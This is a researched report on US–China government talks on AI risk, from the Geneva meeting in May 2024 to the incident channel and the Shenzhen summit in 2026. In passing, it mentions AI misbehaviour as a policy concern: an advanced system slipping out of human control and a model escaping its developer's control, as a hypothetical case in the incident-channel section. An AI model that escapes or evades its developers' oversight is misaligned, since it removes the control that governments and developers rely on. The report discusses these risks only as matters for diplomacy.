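# The first US–China government talks on AI risk (Geneva, 14 May 2024)

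## How the talks were arranged and who took part

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). They reached no agreement and issued no joint statement. The US government called the event "talks on AI risk and safety", while the Chinese government called it the first meeting of the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI". There was no known second round. The two countries' leaders raised AI again when they later met, and in September 2026 officials discussed it through a separate channel for trade.

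The delegates met behind closed doors, and most of what the public knows comes from two readouts, which are government summaries of a closed meeting. A readout needs no approval from the other side and need not be complete, so officials include what their government wants known, usually what their own side said. Both governments published their readouts on 15 May. The American one, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), is three paragraphs long. (The NSC is the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and security policy, and PRC stands for People's Republic of China.) The fuller Chinese version appeared on a WeChat blog run by a department of the foreign ministry, and Geopolitechs, a site on Chinese technology policy, translated it into English. The Chinese government's own English version,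 CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), leaves out every name and agency.

The two readouts agree on the date, the place and the agencies in the room, so these facts can be treated as settled. A point that appears in only one readout is better evidence of that government's priorities than of how the conversation went. The report that the Associated Press filed the next day, PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse of AI' by China*, had to rely on the same two summaries, and it led with the one complaint that each government had chosen to publish. The record of the days before the meeting comes more from the American side, because American officials briefed reporters by telephone. Keaten (2024) notes in *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* that they spoke on condition of anonymity.

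### The commitment at Woodside

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping ordered the talks when they met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate, a country house about 40 kilometres south of San Francisco. Americans call this meeting the Woodside summit, after the town where it was held, and it appears in Chinese texts as the San Francisco summit.

AI was already a source of tension between the two governments. In October 2022 Washington had introduced export controls that stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, and it had added further restrictions a month before the Woodside summit. But both governments had also started to regulate AI at home. China had issued detailed rules on generative AI in July 2023, and Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October. Early in November both countries had endorsed a declaration on AI risks at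 a summit in Britain, as Han (2024) recalled in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*. The two had therefore already discussed AI risk alongside other countries, and at Woodside they promised to discuss it bilaterally.

The two sides described that promise differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), both presidents saw a need for government talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" and make the technology safer. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a two-sentence notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports only that the presidents agreed to "establish" government talks on AI. It gives no purpose for the talks and does not mention advanced systems.

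The longer Chinese account suggests a different purpose for the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the AI talks alongside a working group on counternarcotics among areas for "dialogue and cooperation". According to the ministry, Xi named AI and climate change as areas of common interest, and Biden said the United States was ready to strengthen cooperation on AI. The White House readout contains no such offer. The difference mattered in practice because cooperation on AI could mean building it together, which American officials ruled out before the delegations reached Geneva.

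Both accounts also record a disagreement over chips. Xi told Biden that American export controls and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests" and asked for their removal. Biden answered that the United States would continue to prevent its advanced technology from being used against its own security. Neither account states whether the AI talks the presidents agreed to that day would cover the chips that AI runs on.

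In Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, published by the Carnegie Endowment the day after the summit, Matt Sheehan called the AI commitment a "modest deliverable". He found both the form and the substance of the talks unclear, and judged the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one. He also asked whom Beijing would send, which the summit texts did not specify. Two Chinese bodies had a claim to take part. The Cyberspace Administration of China had led the writing of domestic AI rules, while the Ministry of Science and Technology had headed the delegation to the British summit. They had different concerns and expertise, so American officials needed to know which they would face.

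### From November to May

The talks took place one day short of six months after the two governments committed to them at Woodside. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) describes months of preparation that led up to that commitment.

The first visible step after the summit was a meeting in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024 between Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi. Wang was China's foreign minister, but he attended as head of the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. That post outranks that of foreign minister, and The Diplomat (2024) explains that it is considered the counterpart of Sullivan's. The two men talked for more than twelve hours, and AI was one of many topics, including Taiwan and the Red Sea.

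The Chinese account is also more definite than the American one here. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions "next steps towards" a dialogue on AI in the spring. A senior official repeated this to reporters in the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024), adding that there was no date yet. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) reports that the two sides agreed to hold the first meeting of a "dialogue mechanism" on AI that spring. The words "first meeting" and "mechanism" imply that more meetings would follow, which the American readout did not promise.

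The counternarcotics group, which the presidents had agreed on at the same summit, started work on 30 January. The AI talks began three and a half months later. The subject probably explains part of the delay. Fentanyl precursors were a defined problem with known suppliers, and Chinese authorities had already begun to act against some of them, whereas the two governments still had to agree on what to discuss about AI. Han reports that they held several conversations after November to set an agenda. The official texts do not give the dates of those conversations or who took part.

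Biden and Xi discussed the talks again by phone on 2 April. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping* (2024) lists "talks to address AI-related risks" among the Woodside items on which the presidents encouraged progress, but gives no start date.

Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, announced the talks on 26 April during a visit to Beijing. He told reporters that the two sides had agreed to hold their first talks on AI "in the coming weeks", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue 'in the coming weeks'*, and that they would share views on the risks of advanced AI and how to manage them. In its written summary, the State Department (2024) said only that Blinken and Wang had discussed next steps on a number of Woodside commitments, including the AI talks. Beijing presented the outcome of the same conversation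 as a "five-point consensus". Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach five-point consensus at Beijing meeting* (2024) lists the first meeting of the AI dialogue as the third point, and a commitment to promote cooperation on AI, drug control and climate change as the second. Five months after Woodside, the US was still describing the dialogue in terms of risk and China in terms of cooperation.

On Friday 10 May, American officials held a press call to lower expectations, saying the meeting would be an exchange of views without "deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Both governments confirmed the date on 13 May. The White House named the leaders of its delegation and said the two governments would compare how they understood and dealt with the risks of advanced AI systems. The Chinese foreign ministry gave a wider agenda, which it said both sides had agreed. Xinhua's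 *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) lists its three items: the technological risks of AI, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern". The American announcement did not mention global governance, meaning who writes the international rules and where. The last item on the Chinese agenda was broad enough to let either delegation raise any subject, including export controls.

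### The delegates and their agencies

Two officials led the American side. One was Tarun Chhabra, special assistant to the president and the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, whose work centred on competition with China. The Aspen Security Forum's profile *Tarun Chhabra* credits him with leading the development of US policy on export controls and investment restrictions between 2021 and 2025. The Chinese delegates would therefore be raising their complaint about chip restrictions with one of the people most responsible for them. Chhabra later became head of national security policy at Anthropic, the AI company.

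Seth Center, the other leader, was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Blinken had created the envoy's office to handle the diplomacy of AI, advanced computing, biotechnology and quantum information, and Center had built it up as deputy envoy from its opening in January 2023, according to the State Department's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023). The department's *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* describes the office as its focal point for "strategic competition" and for cooperation with allies. Center had worked as a historian for the State Department and the NSC. He had also led the writing of the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, according to the Sunnylands biography *Dr. Seth Center*.

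China sent Yang Tao, director-general of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which manages relations with the countries of those regions. The duties listed on the ministry's page *The Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs* do not include technology. The choice suggests that Beijing treated the dialogue primarily as part of its relationship with Washington, though technical agencies also took part. Only the Chinese side names Yang. The fuller Chinese readout says he co-chaired the meeting with Center and Chhabra, and Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* repeats this. The US readout names no Chinese official.

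On the agencies the two governments' lists match. The American delegates came from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls. The Chinese delegates came from six bodies:

- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs;
- the Ministry of Science and Technology, which runs national research policy;
- the National Development and Reform Commission, the central economic planning agency;
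- the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator and the main author of the country's AI rules;
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and software;
- the Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the party body that Wang Yi directs.

This was a broader group than the press had expected. Previews by Han and by Dou (2024) in the *Washington Post* mentioned only the foreign ministry and the planning commission. The delegation also partly answers the question Sheehan had asked in November, since Beijing sent both its internet regulator and its science ministry rather than choosing between them, and had its diplomats chair. This suited an exchange of views because the people who write and enforce China's AI rules could hear the American case directly, but it made it harder for Washington to learn which agency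 would handle any follow-up. Neither readout gives the number of participants or the length of the talks, or identifies anyone besides the three leaders.

Neither the US readout nor the Chinese list of participants includes a defence department or ministry, although one of the American officials on the press call had said that delegates would discuss the role of AI systems in military and national security affairs. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han beforehand that he did not expect the talks to go far into military uses. The Woodside summit had also reopened separate channels between the two armed forces, which had held defence policy talks in January, so they could raise the subject there. Neither government explained in its readout whether this was why they stayed away. China-US Focus said later rounds might include defence departments and more senior officials.

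Neither announcement of 13 May gave a reason for meeting in Switzerland, and on the day of the talks the Associated Press' *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024) described the reason as "not immediately clear". The report noted that Geneva presents itself as a hub of diplomacy and international institutions. It added that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency based there with an American head and a Chinese former head, was due to hold its annual "AI for Good" conference in the city later that month. The Associated Press drew no link between the conference and the talks. Meeting in a third country did mean that the two governments didn't have to decide who should host first.

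## What each government wanted and what it said afterwards

American officials explained their aims on the press call of 10 May, before the Geneva meeting. China's aims are harder to establish. The evidence consists of the Chinese readout, Chinese diplomats' arguments at the United Nations (UN) that summer, and the recollections of attendees, only one of whom, an American, is named.

### The American case for talking

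The officials on the call described a narrow meeting about risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems. Keaten reports that the Americans planned to describe the voluntary commitments agreed with leading AI companies and the safety tests they required of AI products. According to Han, delegates would also compare what they meant by "risk" and "safety". The officials expected no joint statement.

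US officials mainly argued that rivals need to talk because they are rivals. One told reporters, as quoted by NY1, that "intense competition requires intense diplomacy" to reduce the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict. In Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), an official compares the talks with American efforts during the Cold War to avoid nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Washington did not trust Moscow then either, but the two governments still found it useful to discuss a danger that threatened both.

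Sullivan later made the case at more length in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He argued that terrorists could use AI against either country, for instance to create a new biological weapon or paralyse essential services. Armed forces that rely on AI to speed up decisions could also start or escalate a conflict that neither government wanted. Winning the AI race would not remove these dangers, so a government that competes hard still has good reason to talk.

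The American officials wanted the meeting to help Washington compete for influence over AI rules, as well as to make the competition safer. One told Han that much of the world would take American ideas about safe AI more seriously if it saw Washington discussing them with China. The officials had consulted allies beforehand and wanted to give the Chinese delegates a "unified message", NY1 reports. Another official told Nextgov that the United States was competing to shape the rules for AI while also looking for some that every country could accept.

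The officials also made clear before the talks what they would not discuss. In *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, Martina and Hunnicutt quote one who ruled out technical collaboration and joint research on the most advanced systems and said that American "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". The best known of those policies are export controls, which Xi had complained about to Biden in person at Woodside.

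### Whether Washington sought a nuclear pledge

The American government wanted China to declare that only humans, and never AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. On 2 May Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, urged China and Russia to make this commitment. He told an online briefing that the United States, France and Britain had already made it, according to The Edge Malaysia.

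It is less clear that the Americans meant to seek the pledge in Geneva. Dean addressed China and Russia together and suggested that a statement would be welcome among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. When reporters on the press call asked whether the United States would give the issue priority, an official said the delegates would probably cover the full range of risks and declined to be more specific, Martina and Hunnicutt report. The official also would not comment to Radio Free Asia on the chances of a pledge.

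The Japan Times (2024) reported nine days after the meeting that about nine officials from each side had talked for seven hours at a Geneva hotel, and that both sides had stressed their wish to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. But China had reasons not to turn that wish into a declaration. Tong Zhao told Han that Chinese policy experts favoured keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but that the topic was "politically unappealing" to the leadership. Sullivan writes that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so a Chinese agreement with Washington would have exposed a difference between Beijing and Moscow. He also writes that the presidents' November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. If so, negotiations had begun by about the time of the Woodside summit and were still under way when the delegates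 met in Geneva.

### The Chinese case

China wanted a broader conversation. It presented AI as a technology for development, argued that the UN should lead in making the rules, and objected to American restrictions.

Chinese officials use the phrase "AI for good" to mean that AI should serve people and be beneficial, safe and fair. Under this principle, it is also a problem if poor countries cannot obtain AI, because they lose its benefits. Discussing only the dangers of the most advanced systems does not help them. The Chinese delegates therefore described how their government was using AI for economic and social development as well as how it managed the risks.

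This emphasis also reflected a different view of the risks. In the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sullivan recalls that the Chinese found American talk of extreme risks, such as people losing control of an advanced system, "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how AI was spreading in China. American companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, while China's government was steering its companies towards industrial uses. Chinese officials could therefore argue that American companies were creating the danger and that the US government should deal with it. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva meeting, doubts that China was as uninterested as it claimed. He said that Chinese technologists follow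 American AI closely, and that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose another path.

China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for international rules on AI. Its ambassador there, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" (Associated Press, *UN adopts China-proposed resolution on closing gap in AI access*, 2024). The argument is that AI will affect every country, and that only the UN gives nearly all of them a say, including the many with no leading AI company and no invitation to smaller meetings. China also stood to gain, because a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, 2024).

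The United States also worked through the UN. It wrote the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024, less than two months before the Geneva meeting. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* summarises the resolution's aims as promoting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and narrowing the gap in access between and within countries. The resolution also calls on governments to protect personal data and human rights and to monitor AI for risks. China co-sponsored it, but only at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

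China then introduced its own resolution, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July. The United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors. The resolution concerns "capacity-building", which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and technology to use AI. Neither resolution is binding, and neither covers military uses of AI. Fu called them complementary.

The Chinese government described its resolution as giving the UN a larger role than the wording supports. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on July 2, 2024* (2024), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents the resolution as support for the UN "in playing a central role". But China's draft, published in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), gives the UN a central role only in "international development cooperation".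 On AI, it recognises that the UN has "an important role" in capacity-building. The United States could therefore co-sponsor the text without accepting that the UN should lead in making rules for AI.

Another clause bears on the dispute over technology, calling for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Fu told reporters that American restrictions did not foster such an environment, and criticised a rule that the US Treasury had proposed in June to limit American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. However, the clause applies to "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, the phrase used in the American resolution, so Washington could answer that the clause does not cover systems it considers a threat.

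### The two readouts compared

The two governments' accounts of the Geneva meeting closely follow these positions. The table compares the White House statement with Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese readout.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the event | A meeting to discuss "AI risk and safety" | The first "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI |
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth", professional and constructive |
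| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance, other issues of concern, and AI for economic and social development |
| International rules | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A widely accepted framework and standards, with the UN in the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" in AI |
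| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |
| Absent from this text only | The restrictions and the UN | Misuse |

Neither government's text mentions the other's complaints, whether China's objections or the American accusations against China. Both texts also omit nuclear weapons, even though The Japan Times reported that both sides had stressed the danger. A subject's absence from the texts is therefore poor evidence that the delegates did not discuss it.

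Only the Chinese readout contains a substantive point of agreement, the very general one that AI brings both opportunities and risks. The White House reported that the two sides had exchanged perspectives, then listed what the United States had said. The two texts are closer on development than the rest of the comparison suggests, because the Americans also spoke of AI's benefits for "developing and developed countries alike".

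Neither government gave a date for a second meeting. The United States promised to keep lines of communication open but did not commit to any particular format. On 2 July Mao said China was ready to "step up" dialogue with the United States on AI, again without giving a date.

English versions of the Chinese complaint also differ in strength. Geopolitechs and the Associated Press used "restrictions and pressure", CGTN used "restrictions and repression", and Global Times used "restrictions and suppression". The Chinese word for the second term, *daya*, is usually translated as "suppression", so the complaint is about a deliberate effort to hold China down as well as the rules themselves.

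### The complaint about misuse

Keaten and Chan note that Adrienne Watson, spokesperson for the White House National Security Council, did not say what kind of misuse she meant or who besides China was responsible. Officials and reporters had raised military use, surveillance and disinformation as possibilities around the time of the meeting.

The evidence is best for military and security uses, because American officials brought these up themselves. On the press call, one official said China was rapidly deploying AI in its civilian, military and national security sectors, often in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies. The official told Radio Free Asia that the delegation would raise its concerns in Geneva about Beijing's use of AI. These remarks come closest to defining the complaint, but they don't identify a system or an incident.

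Keaten and Chan report as background that China has one of the most intrusive digital surveillance systems in the world, with cameras in city streets and tracking through chat apps and mobile phones, and that parts of it use AI. The Commerce Department had cited surveillance of Chinese citizens when it introduced the export controls, so American officials probably counted such surveillance as misuse.

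Some members of Congress feared that China would back the use of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) to spread political falsehoods. An official told reporters that election interference linked to China was not on the agenda but could come up, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China*. Keaten and Chan add that China, unlike the United States, had passed laws against manipulative AI fakes. But those laws apply within China, and the American worry was about what China might do abroad.

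The official who described China's use of AI to Radio Free Asia also said that the United States had taken "targeted actions to address those risks". The official did not list the actions, but the export controls fit the description. If the official meant those controls, Washington saw the restrictions that Beijing regarded as the real problem as a response to Chinese misuse of AI.

### The complaint about restrictions

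The Chinese readout does not name the restrictions either. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, concludes that the complaint "clearly refers" to export controls. China could have had other measures in mind. Biden had signed an order in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. By May 2024 Washington was also considering limits on the export of advanced AI models and on Chinese access to cloud computing, which lets companies rent chips they cannot buy.

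The main export controls date from 7 October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), they were meant to stop China from buying the most advanced chips and from making its own. Exporters needed a licence to sell China high-performance computing chips or parts for a supercomputer, or to supply factories in China capable of making advanced chips. The bureau would normally refuse a licence to supply such a factory if its owner was Chinese. Americans now needed a licence to help factories capable of making advanced chips in China develop or produce chips. The bureau said China used these technologies to build advanced weapons, to speed up military planning and decisions, and to commit human rights abuses.

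A second set of rules followed on 17 October 2023 to close loopholes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes two main changes to the controls on chips:

- The bureau changed the test for deciding which chips needed a licence. It stopped considering how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so designers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing that connection down. It also added a limit on "performance density", roughly a chip's computing power for its size.
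- The licence requirement now followed the buyer. A company with its headquarters in China needed a licence for controlled chips wherever in the world it took delivery, which stopped it from buying them through a foreign subsidiary.

The bureau also extended the controls to more kinds of chipmaking equipment and exempted chips for consumer products. The new chip rule took effect on 16 November 2023, the day after Biden and Xi agreed to hold the AI talks.

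China's objection has some force because the controls apply to the whole country and depend mainly on how powerful a chip is, so they affect a company that wants to train a chatbot as well as one that makes weapons. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, defended the rules by pointing to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian companies and the armed forces share technology. A rule that exempted civilian buyers would not keep chips or know-how from the army if those buyers could pass them on. The Chinese reply is that Washington is protecting its lead. Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, told Global Times that the United States tends to "weaponize" AI to keep its advantage and suppress China's development. Fu argued at the UN that the proposed investment rule would split the world into rival sets of AI standards.

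Neither readout shows how much of the meeting this dispute took up. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. According to Sullivan, the Chinese tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". That suspicion is easy to understand, since the United States is ahead and is withholding the chips China needs to catch up.

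Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. China's list of participants includes technical ministries, but these could have sent diplomatic staff. A "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States eased its controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments, could have linked the two agendas. Singer notes that this idea was rejected in 2024, as one would expect from what American officials said on the press call.

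## What followed, from May 2024 to December 2026

After the Geneva meeting, Biden's officials continued to raise AI with China, but there was no known second session devoted to it. The two governments next held official AI talks on 20 September 2026, just over 28 months later. By then the United States had a different president, and economic officials had replaced diplomats in the talks on both sides.

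### The rest of Biden's term

Sullivan had a chance to arrange a second round in late August 2024, when he visited Beijing for three days of talks with Wang Yi. In a press call on 23 August, a senior official said the two men were expected to advance all three outcomes of the Woodside summit: counternarcotics, military communication, and discussions of AI safety and risk (White House, 2024). The official could cite results on the first two. China had recently placed three fentanyl precursors under legal control, and the armed forces had reopened every agreed channel except the one between theatre commanders. On AI, the official said only that the subject was changing fast and that the two presidents would probably want to keep discussing it. The official gave no date for a second round of AI talks, and no such round is known to have followed the visit.

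A reporter asked on the same call how much of the Woodside programme the next president could undo. The official replied that the next administration would decide how to use these channels. That administration could easily have dropped the AI dialogue, which had met once, had no regular schedule and had produced no text to disown.

Biden met Xi for the last time as president on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, where they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paul Dean of the State Department had asked China for something similar that May. By Sullivan's account, negotiations over the statement had begun at least six months before the Geneva meeting. The Geneva delegates may have contributed to the statement, but there is no direct evidence that they discussed its wording.

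Donald Trump took office in January 2025, and relations soon got much worse. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), the sociologist Junmin Wang describes that spring's "dizzying" confrontation over trade and technology, which the two governments began to wind down only late in the year. They held no AI dialogue in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks then planned for September 2026 as the first on AI under Trump's administration.

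The dispute over export controls, as participants recall it, partly explains the gap, since neither government got what it wanted in Geneva. It explains the lack of enthusiasm in 2024 better than it explains 2025, when Biden's officials had left and the two governments were busy with a trade war.

### AI returns to the agenda

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May 2026, two years to the day after the Geneva meeting. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, another contributor to DigiChina, attributes part of the new interest in AI risk to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the American company Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Chinese officials first suspected hype, or a pretext for denying China the technology. They later worried that American companies would build such tools and keep them from China, leaving its telecommunications and infrastructure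 exposed.

This weakened the case Chinese delegates had made in Geneva for leaving extreme risks to the Americans, because a model that can break into Chinese networks threatens China no matter who builds it. Lee concluded that Beijing now had a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and communication in a crisis.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, writes that the two countries agreed at this summit to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. Reuters made the plan for September talks public on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side, and the topics included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, military power and the effect of AI on jobs. Trump confirmed the report two days later, saying that he and Xi had talked about AI in Beijing and would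 do so again.

Neither government trusted the other much more than before. On the day of the Reuters report, Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese companies had built their models on American ones. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong quoted by Asia Times, expected the talks to yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and correctly predicted that the US would make no concession on export controls.

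### The New York session

The talks of 20 September were part of a trade negotiation. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan, four days before Xi was due at the White House. JPMorgan lent them its headquarters because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

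Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty, and said it was important for the two leading AI powers to become more transparent to each other. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc also cites an earlier report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the Americans planned to bring up AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. They also planned to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

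The Chinese government published much less. The official report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gives AI one sentence at the end and doesn't mention Bessent's proposal. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson, He Yadong, who on 24 September called the session the two sides' "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism, the channel they had been using to negotiate tariffs. The trade consultations were already in their eighth round.

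Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed to open a hotline for AI security incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a report on ifeng, a Hong Kong broadcaster's news site. Beijing confirmed the hotline later, after the presidents had met.

### The Washington summit and the incident channel

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published their lists of results separately, as they had after Geneva, but this time the lists matched on the main points. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, Washington time, and Xinhua published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) the next day. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks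 and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents.

The American and Chinese texts differ in two places. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the Americans promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, while the Chinese promised it "in" November. The Americans also call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use this name. But Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout, so there is little sign that Beijing adopted it.

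The incident channel was the most concrete result the AI talks had yet produced, but the governments left its main terms open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, compares it to the Cold War "red telephone" and notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel's usefulness depends on these details. If a model escapes its developer's control, for example, a government that sees the escape as an internal company matter has no reason to use the channel.

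Chinese negotiators knew this work remained. One person involved told a commentator for a Chinese state media account that time had been very short and that the two sides would take up specifics in November. The resulting article, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggests starting with a shared scale of AI risks, so that both sides mean the same thing by a "major risk" or a "serious" loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. The article also calls for more countries to be involved in AI governance.

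That last wish raised the same disagreement over global governance that had divided the two governments in 2024. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Trump said around the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

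The summit also touched on military risk. Xinhua reports that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This agreement was separate from the AI channel.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, reported by Reuters in The Straits Times, Bessent set out what he expected from the next exchange. Besides the alert channel, he wanted the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The aim was to guard against common risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

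On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report. In 2024 Washington had only been considering limits on this kind of remote access. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) appeared alongside news that Washington had put several Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to China's Alibaba, on its export control blacklist.

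The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the meeting as warm despite the new chip restrictions. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two men had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements.

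He described the agreement in two ways. He first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview he said no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not if a human had approved the wider operation. Either would go further than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. However, the presidents themselves made the Lima commitment, while the details of the Shenzhen one come from a television interview with one side's treasury secretary.

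Evidence from the Chinese side is thinner. In a Caixin headline from the day of the meeting, Xi calls for both countries to keep AI under human control at all times, with no mention of the armed forces. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. They may well have agreed on the principle, but they had not published a rule that anyone could check.

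Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" for AI in an interview with NBC, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregated news report. He said he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed AI.

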